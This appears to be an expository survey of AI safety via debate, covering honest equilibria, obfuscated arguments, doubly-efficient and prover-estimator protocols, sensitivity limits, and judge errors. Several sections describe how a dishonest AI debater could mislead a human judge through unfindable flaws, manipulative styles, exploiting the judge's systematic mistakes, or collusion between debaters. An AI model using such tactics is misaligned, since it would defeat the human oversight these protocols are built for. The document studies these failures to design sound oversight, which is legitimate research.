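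*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises one of Milgrom and Roberts's results as showing that full revelation is the only equilibrium if some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Zero-sum payoffs make this condition more likely to hold, because a mistaken belief that benefits one side must harm the other.

Competition that isn't zero-sum can have the opposite effect. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance is above 50%. Each company can reveal either everything or nothing about its own drug. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, so both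 stay silent. If each company could also publish the facts about its rival's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can obscure what another has revealed. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Constructive vs Toxic Argumentation in Debates*, show that what the audience learns can depend on this assumption. They compare two debates in which the parties have the same zero-sum preferences. The audience learns the whole truth if the second speaker can only add to what the first has disclosed, but learns nothing if the second speaker can only obscure it. In the first debate, either speaker can force full disclosure alone, so each is guaranteed at least its payoff under full disclosure, which is the minimax value because the game is zero-sum. In the second, either speaker can force complete ignorance, so the minimax value is the payoff when the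 audience learns nothing.

Kovařík and Carey prove a general result of the same kind for their debates about features of the world. In these debates, every optimal answer is true whenever one debater alone can reveal all the relevant features.

This route to the truth requires a real difference in the evidence, but not a long chain of arguments. Heckett and Conitzer, whose politician judges two economists by their historical examples, calculate how large the difference must be. If neither side knows what the other could submit, the best error rate the judge can guarantee in general shrinks only in proportion as the stronger side's advantage in the number of possible submissions grows, as it does under the random ranking. If each side knows what the other could submit, the judge can announce a rule whose error shrinks faster than any fixed power of that advantage grows.

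### One honest equilibrium or only honest ones

A debate with an honest equilibrium is easy to design. If the judge ignores both debaters and tosses a coin, each has an even chance of winning whatever they say, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, including the pair in which both are honest. Irving and colleagues hope for honesty in every equilibrium, which is a much stronger condition. Their rules at least permit it, since neither debater has to defend a falsehood.

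In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues for an honest equilibrium in a game that is not zero-sum. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would convince the judge that it is bad. But the judge is fallible, so a false reply may also seem to defeat a good argument. If the verdict comes only at the end, a debater losing to a good argument has nothing to gain by conceding, and might win with a false reply that goes unanswered.

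Demski's remedy is to score every turn. A debater who appears to defeat the previous argument gains 1 point, one who concedes gains nothing, and one whose argument appears to be defeated loses 2. In his example, two AIs debate what to do with a $100 bill. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the owner may have to move, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend could take the kitten and that the owner's colleagues avoid sugar, and the second concedes. Each has gained 1 and lost 2, so both finish on −1.

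The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate may stop at any point. Suppose it ends right after a false reply with probability p, and that otherwise the opponent refutes the reply. If a debater lost only 1 point for a defeat, lying would score 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is more than the 0 points for conceding. With a penalty of 2, lying scores 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. An honest debater who expects honest refutations then prefers to concede.

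As Demski acknowledges, this may not be the only equilibrium. If convincing false replies are always available, a debater who refutes a lie risks losing 2 points to another lie, and may do better to concede at once. In comments on the essay, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the first debater can then lie without penalty. Shah also argued that no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium if every argument, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge, because nothing in the game would distinguish true statements from false ones. If false replies run out before the debate ends, the honest side gets the last word and ordinary zero-sum scoring works. Demski later added a note conceding that the essay gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring.

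Irving and colleagues had already considered rewarding both debaters for behaving honestly, but rejected the idea because the judge has no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could collude on statements that are consistent but all false. Debate depends on each side having a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Demski quotes an example from Kovařík that illustrates this. Suppose that pointing out a flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but may do better to keep quiet if a confused judge makes both sides lose.

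Without zero-sum payoffs, an honest equilibrium strategy also loses its minimax guarantee. In Demski's game, an honest debater who repeatedly faces convincing falsehoods can lose 2 points each time.

A dominant strategy also avoids the problem of several equilibria, because a debater can follow it without predicting what the other will do. Li and colleagues contrast the dominance of honesty in their protocol with the weaker guarantee of an earlier one, where Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice might commit to, but the reply may depend on her strategy. If the players had unlimited computing power and could randomise, the minimax theorem would turn this weaker guarantee into a single strategy for Bob that works against all of Alice's. With limited computing power, Bob may have no such strategy that he can carry out.

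## What if the honest debater cannot find the winning reply?

A winning reply only helps a debater who can find it. In the prime-counting debate, Bob beat a false total because he could count the primes himself, so he always knew which half of the range to pick. Debaters with limited computing power can't always find the winning reply. Some false arguments contain a flaw that nobody can locate in a reasonable time, and a dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is.

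### A flaw that nobody can locate

Suppose the question is whether a number N is prime. Somebody made N by multiplying two secret primes, each about 1,024 binary digits long. Alice falsely claims that N is prime.

A number is prime if no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it, so Alice claims that this range contains no divisor of N. She splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains one. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number divides N.

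The range contains exactly one divisor, the smaller of the two secret primes. So at every split, exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, and Bob wins if he picks the false one each time.

Bob knows that Alice is lying because the Miller–Rabin test, a quick calculation, shows that N has divisors but doesn't find them. To reach the secret prime, Bob would have to pick correctly at about a thousand splits in a row. Nobody knows a fast way to find that prime, and the security of RSA encryption relies on this. Bob has to guess, so the debate almost certainly ends at a number that doesn't divide N. The judge confirms that Alice's last claim is true, and Alice wins.

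This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem of Irving and colleagues, because a winning reply exists at every split and a debater with unlimited computing power would find it by factoring N. Alice can't factor N either, but her strategy doesn't require it.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has very many steps, only a few of them are false, and neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem when people debated physics questions before human judges. Irving and others had already warned that optimal play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create an obfuscated argument on purpose.

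Chess players can't compute optimal play either, so White may fail to win when there is a forced win that neither player can find. But two equally limited players who swap colours can still expect equal scores, and nobody uses the result to learn whether the position was winning in theory. Two equally limited debaters who swap sides in the argument about N also get equal scores, but the false answer wins both times.

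The minimax theorem does not guarantee that the honest debater will win in this case. If each debater can choose only among programs that run within a fixed computing limit, the theorem applies to that smaller game, whose value may favour the debater defending the false answer.

### Why the judge can't dismiss such arguments

Bob could offer his own argument, such as a report that the Miller–Rabin test finds N composite, with a proof that the test is reliable. But Alice can then reply that some step of his proof must be wrong, although she can't say which. Bob says the same about her argument. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, and so will almost any step the judge checks in Alice's argument.

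Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that nobody should expect him to find a secret prime, whereas an error in his proof would be fairly easy to find. Alice's failure to point to an error therefore counts against her.

Other obfuscated arguments are harder to recognise, and Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for them in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false. She claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the second claim is still true, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

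Alice can defend either claim in the same way. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims both "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". After ten rounds, her argument depends on 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

Barnes and Christiano reported that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that they saw no way to distinguish these from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them already had about 30 statements each when less than half written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the last step.

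A judge could avoid being fooled by ruling against every long argument that would fail if one step were wrong. Debate would then be sound, meaning that false answers lose, but it would no longer be complete. Completeness requires that true answers can win, and many true answers have only arguments of this kind to support them.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater could fully verify. Limiting debaters to polynomial time would reduce the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a fast program can check using random choices.

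### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and look for the best protocol within it. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers a question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people. Only the judge consults actual people, so only its questions take up human time.

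The simplest version adds human judgments to cross-examination. Alice writes out her entire calculation, along with the answers she predicts people would give, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, asking a person if necessary.

Alice can't obfuscate here, because "this range contains no divisor" doesn't count as a single step. She would have to write out every division, and there are far too many for her to finish. Bob can check any argument short enough for Alice to write.

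Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any calculation a person could in principle check by reading all of it, an honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If the calculation takes T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, hardly more than solving the problem alone. The number of human judgments stays constant however large T is. The result also covers problems where a debater first has to come up with a plan or solution, as long as the debater can then write out a full argument for it.

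People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. She leaves out one study and predicts that three people in four would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction.

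Small errors in many such predictions could add up. The randomised version therefore requires that shifting every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K². In the worst case, K is proportional to T and the protocol saves nothing. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. The debaters can raise this probability by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

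The main limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the same researchers, discusses why this may be impossible. An AI system may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it solve a problem quickly, but an argument that people could follow might be as long as the training data.

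Alice can write much less by giving only the short version and expanding whichever step Bob challenges, but obfuscation can then return. If 1,000 steps each expand into 1,000 smaller ones, she writes about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But a step in the short version may be a claim like "this interval contains no divisor of N", which Bob can't check.

The post discusses letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. Bob could multiply two primes of his choice and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a divisor in some interval. Since he knows the answer, he would catch her if she lied. This requires Bob to invent problems that he can solve and that Alice can't tell apart from the disputed one. The post gives a counterexample to show that he can't always do this. It uses cryptographic hash functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.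 For one kind of puzzle based on them, it is hard to produce even one example together with its solution.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the right answer is yes.

1. Alice says whether Bob's existing estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and she breaks the claim into sub-claims.
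2. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true. If Alice named the right direction, she gains in proportion to the gap between his existing estimate and the one his new estimates imply. If she named the wrong direction, she loses by the same measure.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

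Suppose Alice again claims that N is prime and splits the range into ten intervals. Bob knows that one interval contains a divisor but not which, so he gives each a probability of 1/10. Alice doesn't know either, so she will probably pick an interval with no divisor, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 1/10. If she splits that interval into ten again, he will probably be off by only 1/100. Her gains depend on the size of his errors, so they are very small, and Bob wins without finding the divisor.

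The general proof shows that Bob can produce estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. The computation he needs, measured in calls to a program like Alice's, grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 64 with two sub-claims and about a billion with ten, so q has to stay small.

The proof also doesn't give Bob a way to find his strategy. It builds the strategy by repeated correction, and each correction requires true answers that only an exponentially long calculation could supply. The finished program is small enough for Bob to run, but training would have to find it some other way. This is a milder form of the original problem, because a good strategy for Bob again exists but there is no known efficient way to find it.

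True answers need a further condition. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 steps all being right. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He is completely wrong about the claim, but his probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains little by picking any of them. A dishonest Bob can therefore defeat a correct argument with the same kind of estimate that protected an honest Bob from an obfuscated one.

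The prover-estimator theorem rules this out by requiring stable arguments. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100.

With a stable argument, Bob can't hide a large lie in many tiny errors. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round. If Bob lies about the main claim, he either returns to the truth later or is exposed by human judgment at the end. What an honest Alice gains then outweighs everything she lost before. She can therefore guarantee herself a minimum expected score against a Bob of any size, provided she can also answer every sub-claim correctly.

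The conclusion about honesty concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses the best reply to it. If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice's probability of answering correctly, averaged over questions, is above 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium, even if she and Bob play only approximately optimally.

"Nearly all" is a strict requirement, since each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, more than 95% of answers are guaranteed to be correct only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600.

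Researchers do not yet know how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that an argument can be made stable if its basic claims rest on enough independent pieces of evidence. Their construction takes majority votes, following an error-correction method by von Neumann. Someone would still have to show that the pieces of evidence are independent.

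In a comment on that post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always seen completeness as the difficulty, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The new protocol still excludes long arguments in which every step must be right, and Barnes did not think it solved the examples from 2020.

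This seems correct. The protocol removes the liar's advantage, but an honest debater with a fragile argument still can't win. Barnes still hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that a future protocol might be able to tell when the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the debaters know the same things, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger model, she might be able to steer the argument in ways Bob couldn't answer.

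### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues later designed a protocol that covers the same stable arguments and gives stronger guarantees. In their example, an AI system called Alice has written a social science paper. A claim in that paper counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Suppose Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the claim, when most papers don't. At least one sixth of all the papers are then false entries, which make up at least a quarter of her list. If Bob checks a random paper from the list, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, even if he doesn't know in advance which entries are false. The chance that sixteen independent checks all miss is at most (3/4)¹⁶, or about 1%.

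Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single false entry could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses at once.

Fractional block sensitivity makes this precise for any rule that combines sub-claims into an answer, not just majority votes. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the overall answer. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition.

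If 66 of 99 papers are supporting, a sensitive block must include at least 17 of the 66, since 49 supporting papers are no longer a majority. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The same calculation works for other numbers of papers.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | False entries needed if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie |
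|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |

The full protocol fixes a sensitivity limit ρ, a depth d and a rule for combining sub-claims. Alice first answers the question. At each level, she breaks the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses if applying the rule to her answers doesn't give the answer she is defending. Bob then calculates the sensitivity, and she loses if it is above ρ. Otherwise he draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

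If Alice's answer to the current claim is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change her answer to the true one. This block has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob draws one of these sub-claims with a probability of at least 1/ρ. When he does, the debate moves to another claim that Alice has answered falsely, and the same reasoning applies. Over d levels, he catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ.

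Suppose the argument has three levels, and every claim splits into 99 sub-claims with a sensitivity of at most 4. The complete argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 basic claims. A single run of the protocol follows one path down, so Alice needs to answer only 297 sub-claims and a human makes one judgment. Each run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64, since 4³ = 64. About 300 runs would all miss it with a probability of at most 1%.

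Alice's argument that N is prime fails under these rules. It requires every interval to be free of divisors, so splitting the range into 1,000 intervals has a sensitivity of 1,000. Splitting it in two lowers the sensitivity to 2, which is within a limit of 4. But she would then need about a thousand levels to reach single numbers, and the rules fix a much smaller depth in advance.

An honest Alice wins every run if she can break the question down within the sensitivity limit and answer all the sub-claims she proposes. But if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, she loses despite telling the truth. Li and colleagues defend this limit by pointing out that people should distrust an argument that depends on uncertain judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong.

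### A strategy that doesn't depend on the opponent

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning reply may depend on Alice's strategy. Suppose she hides her error in one of two sub-claims. If she always picks the same one, Bob can win every time by checking it. But if he learns to check the left one and Alice switches to the right, he never catches her. If he instead picks a sub-claim at random, he catches her half the time whatever she does.

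Bob's draws in the new protocol work in this second way. He calculates them from the structure of Alice's argument, and the guarantee holds whatever strategy she uses. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. An equilibrium guarantees only that neither player gains by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. Models keep changing during training, so a strategy that is good against every opponent is a better target. For prover-estimator debate, by contrast, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends training Bob several times as often as Alice, so that he keeps up with her.

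Drawing papers at random is only approximately dominant. If Bob happened to know which paper Alice had lied about, he could go straight to it and do better in a single run. But after enough runs, he also wins almost every time by drawing at random, so any other strategy can be only slightly better.

The new guarantee also holds for each question separately. A model that is right on 95% of questions could still be wrong on all the ones that matter most, but Li and colleagues' protocol gives Bob the same chance of exposing a false answer on every question.

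### Can any protocol do better?

Li and colleagues prove that their protocol is close to the best possible for each individual argument. Their result applies when every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two of its basic claims are the same. Bob and the judge then need a number of human judgments proportional to ρᵈ, even if they work together, see the entire argument and question Alice as much as they like. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, they need at least 63 judgments to be right 99% of the time whether or not the claim is true. This is because, whatever questions they tend to ask, some set of errors would reverse the result but rarely be covered by those questions.

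The proof treats human judgment as an oracle that the players can only query. Famous results in complexity theory achieve more by examining the internal steps of a computation, but Li and colleagues say that doing the same for human judgment would require something like reading the code behind it.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has a similar condition, though it uses no second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They instead have a single model prove its answer to a judge who spot-checks a few human judgments. One of their methods works if the result would stay the same even with a small fraction ε of those judgments wrong, and the number of checks it needs is proportional to 1/ε. They suggest that rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust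 enough.

Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single model can't convince an efficient judge of every calculation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers being right, the judge has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a calculation because the second debater finds the error, but only if the first debater can write out the whole calculation.

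All of these debate protocols therefore need a suitable way to break the question down. In doubly-efficient debate, the argument must be short enough to write out in full. In the two later protocols, it can be much longer, but each step must tolerate some errors and Alice must be able to answer the sub-claims. Mathematical proofs usually lack this tolerance, since one bad step can ruin them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

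The protocols also need correct human judgments about the basic claims. The randomised version of doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree, but it still treats their typical answer as the truth. In the example with 300 runs, if the judge is always right, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that Alice lied. If the judge instead made an independent mistake in one run out of 100, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 300 runs.

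## What if the judge errs or the debaters are still learning?

The calculation with 300 runs treated the judge's mistakes as random. But debaters who play to win have a reason to find and use arguments that the judge gets wrong. A judge who correctly assesses 99% of ordinary arguments may be wrong much more often about the arguments that strong debaters choose.

### How strong play selects the judge's mistakes

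Suppose a liar speaks last and can choose among 100 closing statements, each with an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge. If the liar picks one at random, the chance of winning is 1%. But a liar who can predict how the judge would respond to each statement wins whenever at least one would work, which happens about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The judge's average accuracy over all 100 statements is 99% in both cases. The average is the wrong measure here because a strong player doesn't pick statements at random.

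The 63% figure assumes that the judge's errors on different statements are independent. If the judge misjudges either all 100 statements in a debate or none, the liar wins only 1% of the time. If every debate contains exactly one statement that would fool the judge, the liar always wins. An average accuracy of 99% is therefore compatible with the liar winning anywhere from 1% to 100% of the time.

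An honest debater can exploit predictability too. Suppose the honest debater speaks first and has 100 possible openings, each followed by its own set of 100 closing statements for the liar. The honest debater needs only one safe opening, meaning one after which none of the liar's statements would work. Each opening has a 37% chance of being safe, so at least one almost certainly is. But if the liar has 1,000 closing statements after each opening and the judge is just as accurate, only about one opening in 23,000 is safe, and the liar wins 99.6% of debates.

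Human mistakes are also not independent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an appeal to first impressions. These styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues assigned the styles to the side accusing the real culprit as often as to the side accusing an innocent suspect.

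None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect alone. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so 8.6 points isn't the effect of an average attempt. A debater trained to win would similarly favor tactics that sway the judge. But the researchers scripted the tactics, so the study doesn't show that models would discover them in training.

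To help debate tolerate a judge's systematic mistakes, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such fraction.

It is hard to decide which questions should count when measuring how often the judge errs. A judge might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters end nearly every debate on a question from that small group. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters put to the judge, as UK AISI points out, but they still have to assume that the judge is usually right about those. A commenter on the proposal worried about the opposite problem, that Bob might overwrite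 every answer that matters to the dispute, since those could be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Alice would then lose even when she was right.

### The digit experiment

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both players see the whole image. One argues for the true digit, and the other commits to a false one. They take turns revealing bright pixels, which they can't fake, until the judge has seen six. The judge is a neural network trained to recognise digits from six random bright pixels. The player whose digit the judge scores higher wins.

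The judge identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels, while the honest player wins the debates on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, these figures fall to 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison is reasonably fair because the honest player is credited with a win on an image only if the true digit beats all nine possible lies, each in a separate game.

The players in this experiment did no learning. A search program chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would rule. Debate cut the error rate from 40.6% to 11.1% even though the liar could also test its moves against the judge in this way. That is encouraging, because a liar choosing misleading pixels could have made the judge less accurate. But the liar still won on 11.1% of images, and a better search wouldn't necessarily reduce that share, because it would help the liar as well.

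When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread over many pairs of digits. In the debates, the lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for instance that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to a dark gap where an 8 would have had ink.

The results also depended on the rule that the liar must commit to one digit. Without it, the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong, and the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

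### A careful judge who runs out of time

A judge can reach a false verdict without making any mistake in reasoning. Kovařík and Carey's example with two relevant features was a small case of what they call a feature debate. In a feature debate, the debaters reveal true facts to a judge who has time for only a limited number, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

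Their full definition of a truth-promoting debate allows a margin of error. A debate is ε-truth-promoting if, in every possible world and under every equilibrium strategy, the winning answer is within ε of the truth.

The optimal answers in a feature debate form an interval. The lower end is the judge's final estimate when the debater arguing for a low number speaks last, and the upper end is the estimate when the debater arguing for a high number does. An optimal answer need not be true, and it can be wrong by as much as the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval.

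The interval shrinks to the true answer when one debater alone can reveal every relevant feature, but if the question depends on even one more feature than a debater can reveal, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Some questions put one side at a disadvantage because its case takes longer to make. Suppose the question is whether 20 features are all 1. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each debater can reveal ten. If all 20 are 1, the honest debater can show ten of them, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the probability that the other ten are also 1 at 1 in 1,024. This is the only optimal answer, although the true answer is 1.

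On other questions, the judge keeps changing sides until the end. Suppose the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and 1s are rare in general but common in the actual world. Each time a debater reveals a 1, the judge is confident that there are no more and reverses the verdict. If enough features are left to reveal, the last speaker can make the judge confident of either answer.

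A dishonest debater can also waste time. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, a dishonest critic might point out a crack, and the defender would then have to spend a turn showing that engineers had repaired it. If the bridge has many repaired cracks, the critic can keep the defender busy until the debate ends, especially if each crack takes several turns to answer.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the speaking order. If this changes the result a lot, the interval of optimal answers is wide and the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Liu and colleagues found that their judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so differences between the stories may explain part of that gap. Passing the test doesn't show that a debate works. In the example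 with 20 features, the order makes no difference, but the optimal answer is almost completely wrong.

Order also makes no difference when each feature is an independent piece of evidence. Each debater then presents their strongest evidence, and there is a single optimal answer. That answer is accurate if the evidence each side leaves out roughly balances. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. One side has three facts that each multiply the odds in its favour by 4, and the other has 100 facts that each divide those odds by 1.1. After each side has presented three facts, the odds are about 48 to 1 for the first side. All the evidence together would put the odds at about 215 to 1 against that side.

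The judge in these examples also knows how common each feature is. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, and warn that failures otherwise confined to unusual worlds might then become common.

### Learning how the judge rules

So far, the debaters have known how the judge would respond. A model in training has to learn this from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues study a series of T debates, or rounds, between a Proposer and a Responder who know which judges they might face but not which one they have. The judge validates the truth, but nobody tells the debaters the true answer. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false.

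The minimax standard still gives the Responder no guidance, because in the worst case it loses all T rounds whatever it does. Even a Responder that agrees with everything counts as optimal, yet it can ruin the learning. In Lechner and colleagues' example, the same yes-or-no question recurs every round, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. One is conclusive, so the judge rules for the truth after hearing it. After the other, the judge adopts whatever answer the Responder endorses. The Proposer doesn't know which argument is conclusive or which answer is true, so it has four combinations of argument and answer to try.

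An optimal Proposer picks a combination at random, keeps playing it as long as it wins, and never plays it again once it loses. If the Responder always objects, every combination loses except the true answer with the conclusive argument. The Proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average before finding that combination and makes no mistakes afterward.

If the Responder always agrees, a Proposer that starts with the false answer and the inconclusive argument wins every round and never changes. It starts there one time in four, so the expected number of false answers over T rounds is at least T/4, or 250 over 1,000 rounds. This happens even though both debaters meet the minimax standard and the judge validates the truth.

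Lechner and colleagues propose judging debaters by regret, which counts only the losses they could have avoided. The Proposer could have won every round, so its regret is its total number of losses, P. The Responder loses R rounds, but it could not have won the U rounds in which the Proposer gave the true answer with an unbeatable argument. Its regret is therefore R − U.

The number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets. The Proposer's answer is true in all U unbeatable rounds, so there are at most T − U mistakes. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T = P + R, and T − U equals P + (R − U), the sum of the regrets. In the example, a Responder that always objects has no regret, while one that always agrees can have a regret of T.

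This problem comes more from the worst-case standard than from rewarding the Responder for winning. A Responder that learned from its losses would have a reason to try objecting and would find that it works.

### Opponents and partners

Debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still learn badly. In Lechner and colleagues' second example, the judge rules correctly on one special question whatever the debaters say. On every other question, the debaters know the answer is no, but the Proposer must guess which of two arguments is conclusive. Against a Responder that always objects, the Proposer guesses wrong half the time, so its worst-case regret is T/2 and no strategy can lower it.

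A Proposer that makes a new guess each time the special question comes up also has a worst-case regret of T/2, so it counts as optimal. If that question comes up in every round, the Proposer answers falsely half the time. Partners who shared the goal of avoiding mistakes would learn the answer from the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

The example is weaker evidence against opposed debaters than it looks. An opposed Proposer could also remember the first verdict and still have a worst-case regret of T/2, so the regret standard allows a foolish strategy but doesn't require one.

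Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate may be promising. But the debaters in their model try to minimise false answers, and a developer can't reward that directly when the true answers are unknown. Rewarding both debaters for the judge's approval would bring back the risk of collusion that led Irving and colleagues to insist on zero-sum payoffs.

### The cost of a few wrong verdicts

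Cooperating debaters can also make more mistakes when the judge sometimes errs. For each set of judges the debaters might face, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the smallest limit on mistakes that any non-random strategy can guarantee when the judge never misrules. If the judge can misrule in k rounds, then for some sets of judges every strategy can be forced into on the order of d times k mistakes.

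The proof again uses a single question that comes up in every round, this time with 4d possible arguments. Exactly one argument convinces the judge if the true answer is yes, and none does if it is no. The two partners can each test one argument per round, so with a reliable judge they need 2d rounds to test them all. A Proposer that alternates between yes and no during those rounds makes d mistakes.

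If the judge may overlook the convincing argument k times, the partners have to test every argument k + 1 times before they can be sure the answer is no. With d = 10 and k = 5, this takes 120 rounds instead of 20, and the alternating Proposer makes 60 mistakes instead of 10. If the answer really is no, the Proposer makes all 60 mistakes even though the judge never errs.

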